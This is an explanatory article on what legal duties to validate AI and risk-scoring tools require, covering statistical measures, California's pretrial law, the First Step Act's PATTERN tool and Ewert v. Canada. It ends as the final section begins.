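# What legal requirements to validate an AI system actually demand

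## The meanings of validation

Validation means checking, with evidence, that a tool does its job for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which it is offered. Many laws and agency rules now require it of software that scores people or helps others make decisions about them. They cover the scores judges see before trial, the credit scores lenders buy, hiring tests, medical devices and, more recently, general AI models. These laws and rules use the same word, but what they require varies a great deal.

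A statute that requires validation may demand much less than a passed test, which is what "validated" suggests in ordinary speech. If a legislature orders an agency to validate its scoring tool but sets no acceptance threshold (a result, fixed in advance, that the tool must reach), the agency can comply by commissioning and publishing a study that finds the tool predicts poorly. It may well go on calling the tool validated. BSI's *Validation* (2023), from the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, covers only means of proving "beyond reasonable doubt" that an end product meets its design intent and performance specification, a stricter standard than few people who draft laws on scoring tools have in mind.

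### Four professions and one word

Some of the confusion over "validation" arises because statisticians, test psychologists, engineers and machine-learning developers each gave the word their own meaning before lawmakers adopted it. A legal text may draw on any of these meanings.

A statistician who validates a prediction model compares its predictions with what later happened. For a hospital tool that scores patients on admission for their risk of a fall, the statistician collects the scores, counts the falls that follow and checks how well the two agree. A model tested on the same patients its developers used to build it will look better than it is, because it has partly fitted the peculiarities of those patients. External validation avoids this problem by testing the finished tool on people, places or dates that were not used to build it. Even then, the result applies to the population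 studied and may not hold for another.

Psychologists who build tests face a harder problem, since nobody can observe conscientiousness or mechanical aptitude directly. They distinguish several kinds of evidence. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with an outcome that matters, such as later job performance. Content validity means that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means that the test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Checking construct validity can reveal errors that the statistician's comparison may miss. If the falls tool learned from recorded falls, and wards with more nurses record more of them, the tool could predict the records very well while partly measuring how closely nurses watch patients.

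Engineers define validation by the product's purpose. Their standard definition comes from ISO 9000, a quality management vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2015 edition defines validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Verification, by contrast, checks that engineers built the product to its specification. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines both words. Under *verification* (2024), the evidence gives confidence that the builders made the system correctly; under *validation* (2024), that they made the correct system. The falls tool could pass verification by computing its score from the right eight inputs within two seconds for every patient, exactly as specified, and still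 be useless on the ward because it picks out the wrong patients.

The engineers' definition is broad about what counts as evidence. Chemists use the same wording, and a note in *validation*, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, allows evidence from a test, alternative calculations or a review of documents. The conditions of use may be real or simulated. One organisation could therefore satisfy the definition with a trial on a working ward, and another with a file of calculations. Engineers also use other definitions. The *Glossary* from ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, lists this one beside several others, including "documented evidence that the system does what it purports to do", which a product could meet without doing anything people need.

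The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the ISO definition into AI policy through its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety and fairness.

Machine-learning developers mean something else by "validation". They usually divide their data into three parts. They use the first, the training data, to set the model's internal numbers, and the second, commonly called the "validation set", to choose among a few trained versions or adjust their settings. They hold back the third, the test data, until the end.

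A good score on that "validation set" does not show that a tool is fit for use, because data used to choose a model can no longer give a fair estimate of how good it is. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the falls tool, each of which is truly right 80% of the time, and tests them all on the same 200 patients. Chance alone spreads their scores by about three percentage points either way. If the versions err independently, the best of the twenty will typically score around 85%. The developer picks that one, but it should score only around 80% on the next 200 patients.

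The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses the conflict between the two meanings in a draft for device makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft advises them not to use "validation" for training and tuning in their applications, and reserves the word for evidence that a device can "consistently" meet the requirements of its intended use. The FDA's glossary of AI terms uses "tuning data" instead, and adds that test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. A group of national device regulators makes the same distinction in the April 2026 draft of IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), treating tuning as part of model building and validation as a later step. The EU's AI Act, however, defines "validation data" in the developers' sense.

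### Ranking, calibration and base rates

Most validation studies of scoring tools report the AUC ("area under the curve") as their main result. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk the tool reports would not change it.

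Calibration is the agreement between the predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. In an example from the FDA glossary, if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 of those patients have it. A tool that gives every patient the ward's average risk can be well calibrated but is useless for telling which patients are at higher risk.

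What a score means in practice depends on these measures and on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population. In an invented example, the developers of the falls tool built it on a geriatric ward where 30% of patients fall. It flags 80% of the patients who go on to fall (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 80% of those who do not (its specificity). A surgical ward where only 5% of patients fall then adopts the tool, and its sensitivity and specificity both stay at 80%.

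| Per 1,000 patients | Geriatric ward | Surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who fall | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged, and fall | 240 | 40 |
| Flagged, and do not fall | 140 | 190 |
| Share of flagged patients who fall | 63% | 17% |
| Share of unflagged patients who fall | 10% | 1% |

The share of flagged patients who fall drops from about 63% to about 17%, although the tool has not changed and works on each kind of patient exactly as before. There are simply far more patients who will not fall, and a fifth of them still set off a flag. In symbols, for a base rate p:

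share of flagged who have the outcome = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The AUC, meanwhile, is the same on both wards. For a tool that only flags or does not flag, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.80. It compares pairs of patients, one who fell and one who did not, so it does not depend on how common falls are. A validation study that reported only the AUC would therefore give the same reassuring figure for both wards, even though about five in six flags on the surgical ward would be false alarms.

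Recalibration can correct part of this by adjusting a tool's scores or cut-offs to a new population without rebuilding it. On the geriatric ward, the odds of a fall are 30 to 70 before anyone consults the tool. A flag multiplies those odds by four (80% divided by 20%), which gives 120 to 70, or a 63% chance of a fall. On the surgical ward, the odds start at 5 to 95, and the same flag raises them to 20 to 95, or 17%. Recalibration uses the local starting odds, so surgical nurses who see a flag read 17% instead of 63%. They may still find the flag worth acting on, since flagged patients on that ward fall about thirteen times as often as unflagged ones.

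Recalibration cannot make the tool better at distinguishing patients who will fall from those who won't. For 63% of its flags on the surgical ward to be correct while it still catches 80% of falls, its false-alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 2.5%. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms, but the tool then misses more falls.

It is also optimistic to assume that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in surgical patients. They may fall for different reasons, such as anaesthetic or pain medication, which a tool built on data from frail older people would capture poorly. If both rates dropped to 60%, the AUC would drop to 0.60. After recalibration, a flag would mean a 7% risk and no flag a 3% risk, which would be accurate but hardly worth a nurse's time. Recalibration also doesn't fix a bad outcome measure, because a tool adjusted to recorded falls still predicts recorded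 falls rather than actual falls.

The new ward needs its own outcome data to learn which of these situations it is in. Testing the tool again on the population where it is in use or soon will be is called local revalidation. It can be slow, because at a 5% base rate a thousand patients include only about fifty falls. A tool that hasn't been moved can also need revalidation because of data drift, which the FDA glossary describes as a change over time in the data that reach a deployed model. Its causes include changes in patients, in disease trends and in how hospitals collect data.

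### How a duty to validate binds

How much a validation requirement matters also depends on the kind of text that contains it. Statutes, which legislatures pass, and regulations, which agencies issue under powers that statutes give them, bind the people they cover. (In the European Union, a "regulation" is itself legislation, and the AI Act is one.) Guidance states what an agency expects and is not binding in the same way. FDA says of its own guidance that companies may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations, and that "should" marks a recommendation. The agency's AI glossary is educational material and does not count even as guidance. Still, a company that wants FDA's permission to sell a device has good reason to follow the guidance, because the agency that wrote it will review the application and can request more evidence.

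Bodies such as ISO write technical standards, and following them is voluntary until a law gives them force. A regulator can incorporate a standard by reference, which makes its text part of the regulation. FDA did this with ISO 13485, a quality standard for medical devices, effective February 2026. The European Union links standards to law more loosely, through harmonised standards. A company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but it may try to show compliance another way.

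The edition a text cites matters because definitions can change. FDA's rule cites the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. NIST's framework, which is itself under revision, quotes the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions. According to ISO, ISO 9000 supplies concepts and vocabulary, while its sister standard ISO 9001 sets requirements. A lawmaker who borrows the ISO 9000 definition of validation therefore gets no test for whether a system meets it. A company can also meet a standard and still break the law. The British edition, BSI's *Quality management* (2026), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

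### Five questions for any validation requirement

Since the word settles so little, the way to find out what a law demands is to put the same questions to each text:

1. Who must validate? A developer knows how the tool works and a user knows the local population, so a duty that falls on the developer alone can leave the surgical ward's problem to nobody.
2. What must they measure? The candidates include ranking, calibration, error rates for particular groups, and whether decisions improve when people use the tool.
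3. On whose data, and against what outcome?
4. What result suffices? Many texts are silent here, and a duty to study a tool is then all that remains.
5. When must they repeat the work, and what follows if the tool fails?

NIST's framework assigns responsibility jointly to everyone who builds or uses the system. It recommends measures such as false positive and false negative rates, along with evidence that accuracy holds beyond the training conditions. Test sets should represent the conditions of expected use, but the framework prescribes no particular outcome to test against. It leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgment. It describes continued testing or monitoring as the common way to assess a system after deployment, but sets no timetable. The framework is voluntary, so an organisation whose system falls short on all of these points faces no penalty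 under it.

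## Criminal risk scores in the United States: California's pretrial law and the First Step Act

American courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate whether someone will miss a court date or commit another crime. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether to release a person before trial. The federal prison system uses one to decide how fast prisoners can earn time credits toward earlier release or an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement. Most scores are sums of points for a person's age, criminal record and similar facts. NIST only recommends that organisations validate such tools, but California's Senate Bill 36 requires it of local agencies that score people before trial, and the federal First Step Act requires it of the Department of Justice.

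### From "demonstrated" to "measure"

Senators Hertzberg and Mitchell introduced Senate Bill 36 in December 2018. Its opening findings criticised money bail, under which people stay in jail because they cannot pay, and presented tools "validated by scientific research" as a better way to decide whom to release. The operative part of that first version, the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2018), only required counties to keep data on their tools. Legislators added the duty to validate in March 2019 and rewrote the definition of validation twice before passing the bill that September.

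| Version (2019) | Meaning of "validated" or "validate" | Groups named in the definition | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Research has shown the tool, and each factor in it, to be accurate and reliable and to minimise bias | None | Every six months |
| 4 June | Scientifically accepted methods have shown that the tool assesses risk accurately and minimises disparate impact | Race, ethnicity, gender, age, economic circumstances, disability | Every three years |
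| 6 September (enacted) | The agency has used scientifically accepted methods to measure the tool's accuracy and any disparate effect or bias | Gender, race, ethnicity | Every three years |

The important change to the bill's definition of validation was from demonstrating a tool's accuracy to measuring it. In the March version, the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019), a validated tool was one that research had "demonstrated" to be accurate. The Legislature kept that word in June but removed it in the September amendment. As enacted, section 1320.35 of the Penal Code defines "validate" as "using scientifically accepted methods to measure" both the tool's accuracy and reliability in assessing the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, and "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity.

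Under the June text, a county whose tool ranked people no better than chance could not have called the tool validated, and would have been in breach once the deadline passed. That county complies with the enacted text if it publishes the result.

The softer wording is defensible. The June text gave no figure for "accurately" and named nobody to judge whether a tool met the standard, so a county could not have known in advance whether it complied. "Minimize disparate impact" was even harder to apply. When two groups have different recorded arrest rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot be well calibrated for both and also make errors at the same rates for both, and the draft did not tell counties which to prefer. Any county can comply with a duty to measure, but no agency has to act on the results. The aim to "reduce biases" remains in the section's statement of intent and in a duty on the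 Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts. The council had until July 2022 to send the courts and the Legislature recommendations for mitigating bias in pretrial decisions.

California's pretrial law requires validation by any local public agency that chooses to score people before trial and passes the scores to a court. The agency must use its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar jurisdiction in California. It must publish its validation studies, along with every item in the tool and the points each item carries. It may not choose a tool if it could not publish this information, which excludes vendors who keep their formulas secret. The enacted deadline for the first validation was 1 January 2021, though the Judicial Council of California's web page *Pretrial Release* gives 1 July 2021. After that, the agency must validate the tool again at least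 every three years.

The council keeps a list of agencies that have complied. The section sets no acceptance threshold or penalty, and it does not require an agency to stop using a tool that performs badly.

Since January 2018, California has had a stricter definition of validation for risk scores used in sentencing. The California Rules of Court's *Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025) defines a validated instrument as one that research has "demonstrated" to be accurate and reliable for "the specific population on which it was validated". Under that definition, a county cannot rely on another county's validation without showing that its own population is similar. The commentary, which draws on the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, adds that a change to any risk factor makes revalidation necessary. But the standard only says what courts "should" do, while the binding pretrial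 statute defines validation less strictly.

### One tool in two counties

The state's 2019 budget paid for a pretrial pilot programme in 17 courts and gave the Judicial Council money to help those courts validate their tools. So the council, rather than each county, carried out the studies, which made them somewhat independent of the tools' makers and users.

Sacramento and Sonoma both use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. It considers a defendant's age, current charge, and criminal and court history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest on separate scales from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. For example, a 21-year-old with no convictions who has another charge pending and missed one court date last year would be at level 4 on both scales. On the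 court scale, the pending charge adds one point and the missed date adds two, and a total of three corresponds to level 4. On the arrest scale, the defendant's age adds two points, the pending charge three and the missed date one, and a total of six corresponds to level 4.

To test the tool, the council linked records from jails, probation departments, courts and the state's Department of Justice. It kept only bookings where the person had left jail before trial and the case had ended. For Sonoma, the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023) began with 5,240 assessments and ended with 1,761 usable bookings. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022), published six months earlier, is the same kind of study for Sacramento. For Sacramento, the table gives the bands in which the council placed the AUCs.

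| | Sonoma | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2020 to January 2022 | October 2019 to January 2022 |
| Booked for a felony | 42% | 93% |
| Black, Hispanic, White | 7%, 41%, 49% | 37%, 20%, 36% |
| Missed court | 27% | 26.5% |
| New arrest | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| New conviction | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| New violent arrest | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| AUC, missed court | 0.725 | "good" (0.64 to 0.70) |
| AUC, new arrest | 0.729 | "fair" (0.55 to 0.63) |
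| AUC, new conviction | 0.658 | "fair" (0.55 to 0.63) |
| AUC, new violent arrest | 0.595 | "fair" (0.55 to 0.63) |

The bands come from a scale that Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh published in 2013, on which 0.71 or higher counts as "excellent". The labels are generous, since a tool that scores 0.71 still puts about 29 of every 100 pairs of people in the wrong order.

Sonoma's violent-arrest flag is an example of "fair" predictive accuracy. The tool flagged 264 of the 1,761 people. About 30% of them had a new violent arrest before their case ended, compared with 12% of the people without a flag. The flag therefore has some predictive value, but it identified only about 79 of the 253 people who had a violent arrest, or 31%. The published AUC of 0.595 is the average of the flag's sensitivity (31%) and specificity (88%).

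The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of statistic. The statute refers to "the commission of a new criminal offense", which nobody can observe directly, so the council used arrests, filed charges and convictions as stand-ins. In Sonoma, nearly half of the people had a new arrest and about one in eight had a new conviction. The same scale scored 0.729 against arrests and 0.658 against convictions. The council warns that court reports to the state are incomplete, so missing records may explain some of the gap between the arrest and conviction results.

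Sacramento's results are clearly weaker than Sonoma's, although both counties use the same formula. One possible reason is that nearly everyone in the Sacramento sample faced a felony charge, and people who are more alike are harder to rank. Sacramento could not have learned of this weakness from Sonoma's figures or from the statewide study a year earlier. That study, the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), rated the PSA "excellent" at predicting new arrests, but it pooled five counties, and Los Angeles supplied 13,247 of the 14,849 bookings.

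The Sonoma study reports no measurement of bias for Black defendants, although the statute requires a measurement of bias by race and the council presented the study as fulfilling the statute. The council reports results for a group only if it has more than 200 members, and Sonoma's sample included 128 Black people. That rule is sensible, since results for a smaller group could be unreliable. The study found no significant difference in AUC between White and Hispanic people for any outcome, though Hispanic people were somewhat less likely than White people with the same score to face new charges. It also found no significant differences between men and women, but the sample included only 287 women, so the AUC for missed court among women could lie anywhere from 0.62 to 0.76.

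Sacramento had enough people in each group, and the results there are more troubling. The AUC was about the same for Black, Hispanic and White people, so the tool ranked people within each group about equally well. But Black people were less likely than White people with the same score to miss court or to have a new arrest, charge or conviction. For those four outcomes, the score overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to White defendants. For violent arrests, it understated their relative risk. Calculating the AUC for each group cannot reveal these differences, because the AUC does not measure calibration.

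In Sacramento, women were more likely than men with the same score to miss court or have a violent arrest, but in the pooled statewide study they were less likely to have any of the bad outcomes. A local study can therefore find bias in the opposite direction from a statewide one.

Neither county had to act on its results, and there is little sign that either did. Sacramento's probation department posted the study on its website, as the law requires. The study's only proposal was more research into the causes of the differences and into possible changes to the tool's factors or weights. The Judicial Council of California made its recommendations on bias separately, in *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), which it sent to the Legislature more than six months after the statutory deadline. Section 1320.35 does not require counties to follow the recommendations, and it is unclear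 whether Sacramento then changed how it used the scores. Sonoma had made its major change before either of its two validations, when it replaced a locally built tool with the PSA under the pilot programme that began in July 2020 (Sonoma County, 2022). It was still using the PSA more than a year after the second study, according to Sonoma County's *AB109 Steering Committee DRAFT Notes* (2024).

Smaller counties can comply with far less evidence. Sutter County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 & AB 3364* relies on data from Calaveras and Tuolumne counties, on the ground that they are similar to Sutter. The statute allows this, but the council's 2021 study had only 63 and 17 usable bookings from those two counties, and the council marked both samples as too small to give any result.

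Future studies may be harder to pay for. Agencies must validate whether or not they have state money, but the council used state money to produce the studies described here. The Chief Probation Officers of California (2026) say the state cut pretrial funding significantly in its 2025 budget. The council's annual report on pretrial outcomes covers only the pilot courts because other courts do not have to supply data on individuals (Judicial Council of California, 2024).

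### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

A person who stays in jail until trial cannot skip a court date or commit a crime in the community. The council's studies therefore leave these people out, and the people who remain are not a random sample of everyone the tool scored. The 2021 study started with 134,253 assessed bookings and ended with 23,353. It excluded many because their cases were still open, but even among Sonoma's 3,567 bookings with closed cases, only about half of the people had left jail before trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the label (what the person went on to do) exists only for people whom someone decided to release.

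A study that counts only released defendants can badly underestimate a tool's accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool gives 500 people a low score and 500 a high score. If the judge released them all, 20% of the low scorers and 50% of the high scorers would miss court, and the tool's AUC would be about 0.67. Instead, the judge releases every low scorer but only 100 high scorers, choosing those with steady jobs and family in the courtroom. Of these 100, 20 miss court. Among the people released, the failure rate is therefore 20% in both groups and the AUC is 0.5, so a useful tool appears to predict no better than chance.

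The error can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose that 30% of both low and high scorers would miss court if released, so the score has no predictive value. The judge detains 100 of 500 low scorers for reasons the tool ignores, such as a recent threat to flee, and 60 of those detained would have missed court. Of the 400 low scorers released, 90 miss court, or 22.5%. If released high scorers still miss court at a rate of 30%, the score appears to predict who will miss court even though it doesn't.

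The most serious consequence for a tool that informs decisions about jail is that some of its errors cannot be observed. If a judge detains someone because a score wrongly marked them as dangerous, nobody can see that they would have behaved well if released. Although such people have the most reason to complain, a validation study cannot count them.

Defenders of these studies usually reply that selection makes a tool look worse than it is, so the published AUC is a minimum. Judges tend to detain people with high scores, which leaves a released group with a narrower range of scores that is harder to rank. This argument is often plausible, but it assumes that judges act mainly on the score or on factors that correlate with it, which is not true in the second example. The council's studies did not examine how judges used the tool, so they cannot show whether the assumption holds.

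Released people are sometimes the right population for validating a risk score. If a county uses the score only to decide how closely to supervise people it will release anyway, their outcomes are the ones that matter. But supervision complicates the evidence, because closer supervision of high scorers may prevent some of the failures the tool predicted. The council also judged Sacramento's supervision data too poor to use.

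Researchers can also look for releases that did not depend on how risky a person seemed. When a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the outcomes of those extra people help fill the gap in the data. The method provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge would detain. A sudden change of policy can serve the same purpose. In April 2020, California's Judicial Council set bail at zero for most misdemeanours and lower-level felonies to reduce jail populations during the pandemic. But many of the people who benefited were released without a risk score, which limits the usefulness of their outcomes for validation.

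The most cautious method is to calculate the best and worst cases. About 475 of Sonoma's 1,761 released people missed court. If none of the other 1,806 would have missed court, the failure rate for all 3,567 would be 13%. If all of them would have, it would be 64%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide, and any narrower estimate would depend on assumptions about people whom nobody observed.

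### PATTERN and the First Step Act's annual duty

This problem mostly doesn't affect the federal prison score, because nearly all federal prisoners are eventually released, whatever their score. The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, required the Department of Justice to create a system for assessing prisoners' needs and risk of reoffending, and to review, validate and publicly release it every year. Under the Act, the department's reviewers check how well the score predicts reoffending, whether it is neutral between racial and ethnic groups, and whether prisoners can change their scores while in prison.

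The department's risk tool is PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It has four formulas, which cover general and violent reoffending for men and for women. General reoffending means any return to federal custody or any new arrest within three years of release, apart from minor traffic offences. The points place each person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in programmes, or 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has not risen over two assessments.

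After public comment on the first version of PATTERN, from July 2019, the Justice Department removed two items suspected of widening racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice, its research agency. Version 1.2 went into use in January 2020. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020) describes how officials soon also used PATTERN to help decide who could leave prison early during the COVID-19 pandemic. At that point the department had not yet completed any annual review of the tool.

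When the first review appeared in January 2021, the institute's outside consultants reported discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the items. Some were typos in the published scoring, which the Bureau of Prisons corrected on its forms. Correcting the weights took longer because the department wanted an independent committee and the attorney general to review the plan first. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) presented the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, that December, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79. The department adopted version 1.3 in spring 2022, so prison staff kept using weights based on faulty data for more than a year after the consultants' report. Even so, this is the best evidence in either law's record for requiring repeated validation, because the errors might have lasted much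 longer without the duty to go back to the data.

The latest review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), by Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research organisation RTI International. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, a later group than in any earlier review. AUCs based on the last assessment before release ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, slightly below the 2021 figures but good for a tool applied to new people. Among men, 9.6% of those rated minimum risk reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% of those rated low, 58.9% of those rated medium and 77.5% of those rated high.

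Scores from the first assessment in prison predicted less well, with AUCs from 0.709 to 0.748, although prisoners start to earn credits based on those early scores. The prisoners studied had left before the bureau began scoring everyone in its custody, so the researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. This tests the formula more than how staff use it. For example, Hester and Labrecque note that the bureau counts prisoners on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as taking part, while the validated version of the tool does not.

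The report also shows that an AUC is a poor guide to decisions at a cut-off. The general formula for women had the highest three-year AUC of the four, 0.776, yet it placed 64% of the women who reoffended in the minimum and low groups. The general formula for men placed 30% of the men who reoffended in those groups. Among prisoners who did not reoffend, the general formulas rated 29% of the men and 11% of the women as medium or high risk, which made them ineligible for the extra credits.

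PATTERN has the same kind of racial problem as the PSA in Sacramento. At the same score, Black, Hispanic and Asian people reoffended less often than White people, so the general formulas overpredict their risk relative to White prisoners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the gaps in GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026):

| General formula, relative to White prisoners of the same sex | Men | Women |
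|---|---|---|
| Black | Over 6% too high | 8% too high |
| Hispanic | 4% too high | Over 4% too high |
| Asian | Over 9% too high | 10% too high |
| Native American | Nearly 13% too low | 11% too low |

The consultants found much the same pattern when they reran version 1.2, so the 2021 rebuild neither caused nor fixed it. In 2022 the department moved the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact but did not change the underlying predictions. According to GAO, the overprediction for Black men and women has worsened since the earlier reviews, while the overprediction for Hispanic men has lessened.

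Part of the difficulty may be that PATTERN's predictions are checked against rearrests, which depend on police decisions as well as on what a person did. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, rearrest figures overstate how often Black people reoffend, and PATTERN's true overprediction for them is larger than the table shows. In September 2023 the bureau began work with the University of California, Berkeley, on using reconvictions instead. GAO found in January 2026 that it was still too early to tell whether the data would be usable.

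The evidence is better on the Act's requirement that scores can change. Men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points between their first and last assessments, and about a third of that drop came from getting older. Within three years, 35.5% of men who moved to a lower risk level reoffended, compared with 47.4% of men who stayed at the same level and 64.8% of men who moved to a higher one.

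The needs half of the system was first checked much later. The bureau uses a separate set of assessments for matters such as substance use, education and trauma, and the department did not publish its first validation of them until September 2024. GAO reports that some of the initial assessments did not measure the needs they were meant to measure, which is a failure of construct validity. The validators made ten recommendations, and in January 2025 bureau officials were still considering which were feasible.

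The validators are only partly independent. The National Institute of Justice developed PATTERN and hires the researchers who review it, and the Bureau of Prisons supplies the data. Still, the researchers have reported problems, including the coding errors and the racial gaps. They have also submitted their methods to academic review, publishing a version of the work as *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) in *Crime and Delinquency*.

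The department has kept only loosely to the annual schedule, although GAO says it has validated PATTERN "on an annual basis". Reviews appeared in January 2021, December 2021, 2023 and August 2024, with none in 2022. The August 2024 review was still the newest when GAO published its report in January 2026, and by then the most recent evidence concerned people who had left prison more than six years earlier. The three-year follow-up period makes some delay unavoidable, but going 17 months without a new review was avoidable. A separate duty to send Congress an annual report on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it.

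## Using a risk score on people it was not built for: Ewert v. Canada and State v. Loomis

California's pretrial law and the First Step Act each require someone to study a risk score. Without such a statute, a person who doubts that a score works for people like him has to find that duty elsewhere in the law. Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner in Canada, found it in a general rule about accurate information. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, relied on his constitutional right to due process and lost, though the judges attached warnings to the score used against him.

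### A general duty of accuracy

Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used five psychological and actuarial tools to assess prisoners like him. (An actuarial tool uses a fixed formula to turn facts about a person into a score.) One of the five was the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a psychopathy test that psychologists also use to predict reoffending. The other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Scores from some of the tools were among the factors in decisions about Ewert's security level, parole prospects and requests for escorted absences. The developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

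Ewert first complained in April 2000. The Correctional Service of Canada conceded that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders, promised to get an outside opinion, and never got one. In 2005 it told him that a review was under way. Federal judges dismissed his first court case in 2007 and his appeal in 2008, partly because they expected that review to address his complaint. When a later case reached trial, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

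That later case led to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The outcome depended on section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure the information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The section doesn't mention tests, validation or culture. The government argued that it was about record-keeping, so the service only had to copy a prisoner's score correctly into his file.

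Seven of the nine judges disagreed. They reasoned that the section covers "any information", and a finding that a man is a psychopath, or is likely to commit another violent crime, is information about him in the ordinary sense of the word. Where Parliament wanted a neighbouring section to cover only certain kinds of information, it listed them. The government had also praised the tools as objective because scientists can validate their results, and the majority took that as another reason to expect the service to check them.

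The government then argued that a risk score cannot be "accurate", only a stronger or weaker predictor. The majority replied that, for risk scores, the duty of accuracy can mean relying on scores that predict strongly rather than scores that predict poorly. The expert witnesses on both sides had also treated validity as a kind of accuracy.

The case depended on what Ewert had to prove. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against him because he had not shown that the tools gave, or probably gave, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court rejected this test. The section requires the service to take steps, so Ewert only had to show that it had reason to doubt its tools and did too little about it. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had tested some other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them for that group. It did no research on these five tools,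 although such research would have been feasible, if difficult.

The majority also drew on section 4(g), which requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. The majority read this as a duty to pursue equal outcomes, and told prison administrators to stop assuming that identical treatment is fair to everyone.

### The claims that failed and the order that followed

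Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he lacked evidence that the service had not gathered. To show that the tools deprived him of liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. His own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate. The equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Ewert also proposed a new constitutional principle, that the state must obey the law, but he offered no detailed argument for it.

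Ewert's constitutional claims failed because there was too little evidence about whether the risk tools were accurate for Indigenous inmates, but he won his statutory claim because of that same gap. When the law only imposes a duty to avoid harm, the claimant has to prove harm, and he usually can't do so without the institution's data. A duty to take reasonable steps instead holds the institution responsible for not knowing what it could have found out.

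The Court declared that the service had breached section 24(1). If the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had "at a minimum" to research whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for that group or change how it used them. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, a plain-language summary for the public, goes further than the judgment by stating that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

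As orders go, it was mild. The declaration cancelled no decision about Ewert, and the Court did not revive the trial judge's injunction, which had barred the service from using the results on him. It set no deadline and did not tell the service to report back. If the service again did nothing, Ewert or someone like him would have to start new proceedings. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, discuss the case partly as one about access to justice, and eighteen years of complaints make that easy to understand. (The two lawyers had represented Aboriginal Legal Services, which intervened in the appeal.)

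Justices Rowe and Côté dissented on the statute. They would have limited section 24(1) to facts such as age or criminal record, which are either right or wrong. Validity is a matter of degree, and the majority did not say how valid a tool must be to count as accurate. It also did not say whether the service must test a tool separately for Métis and other Indigenous prisoners, for people who live on reserves and those who don't, or for men and women.

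### What happens to a score in a new population

Hart's uncertainty covered two faults. A score can still rank people well but misstate their risk, as the falls tool did on its new ward, or it can stop ranking them well. In the invented figures below, half the people in each group get a high score.

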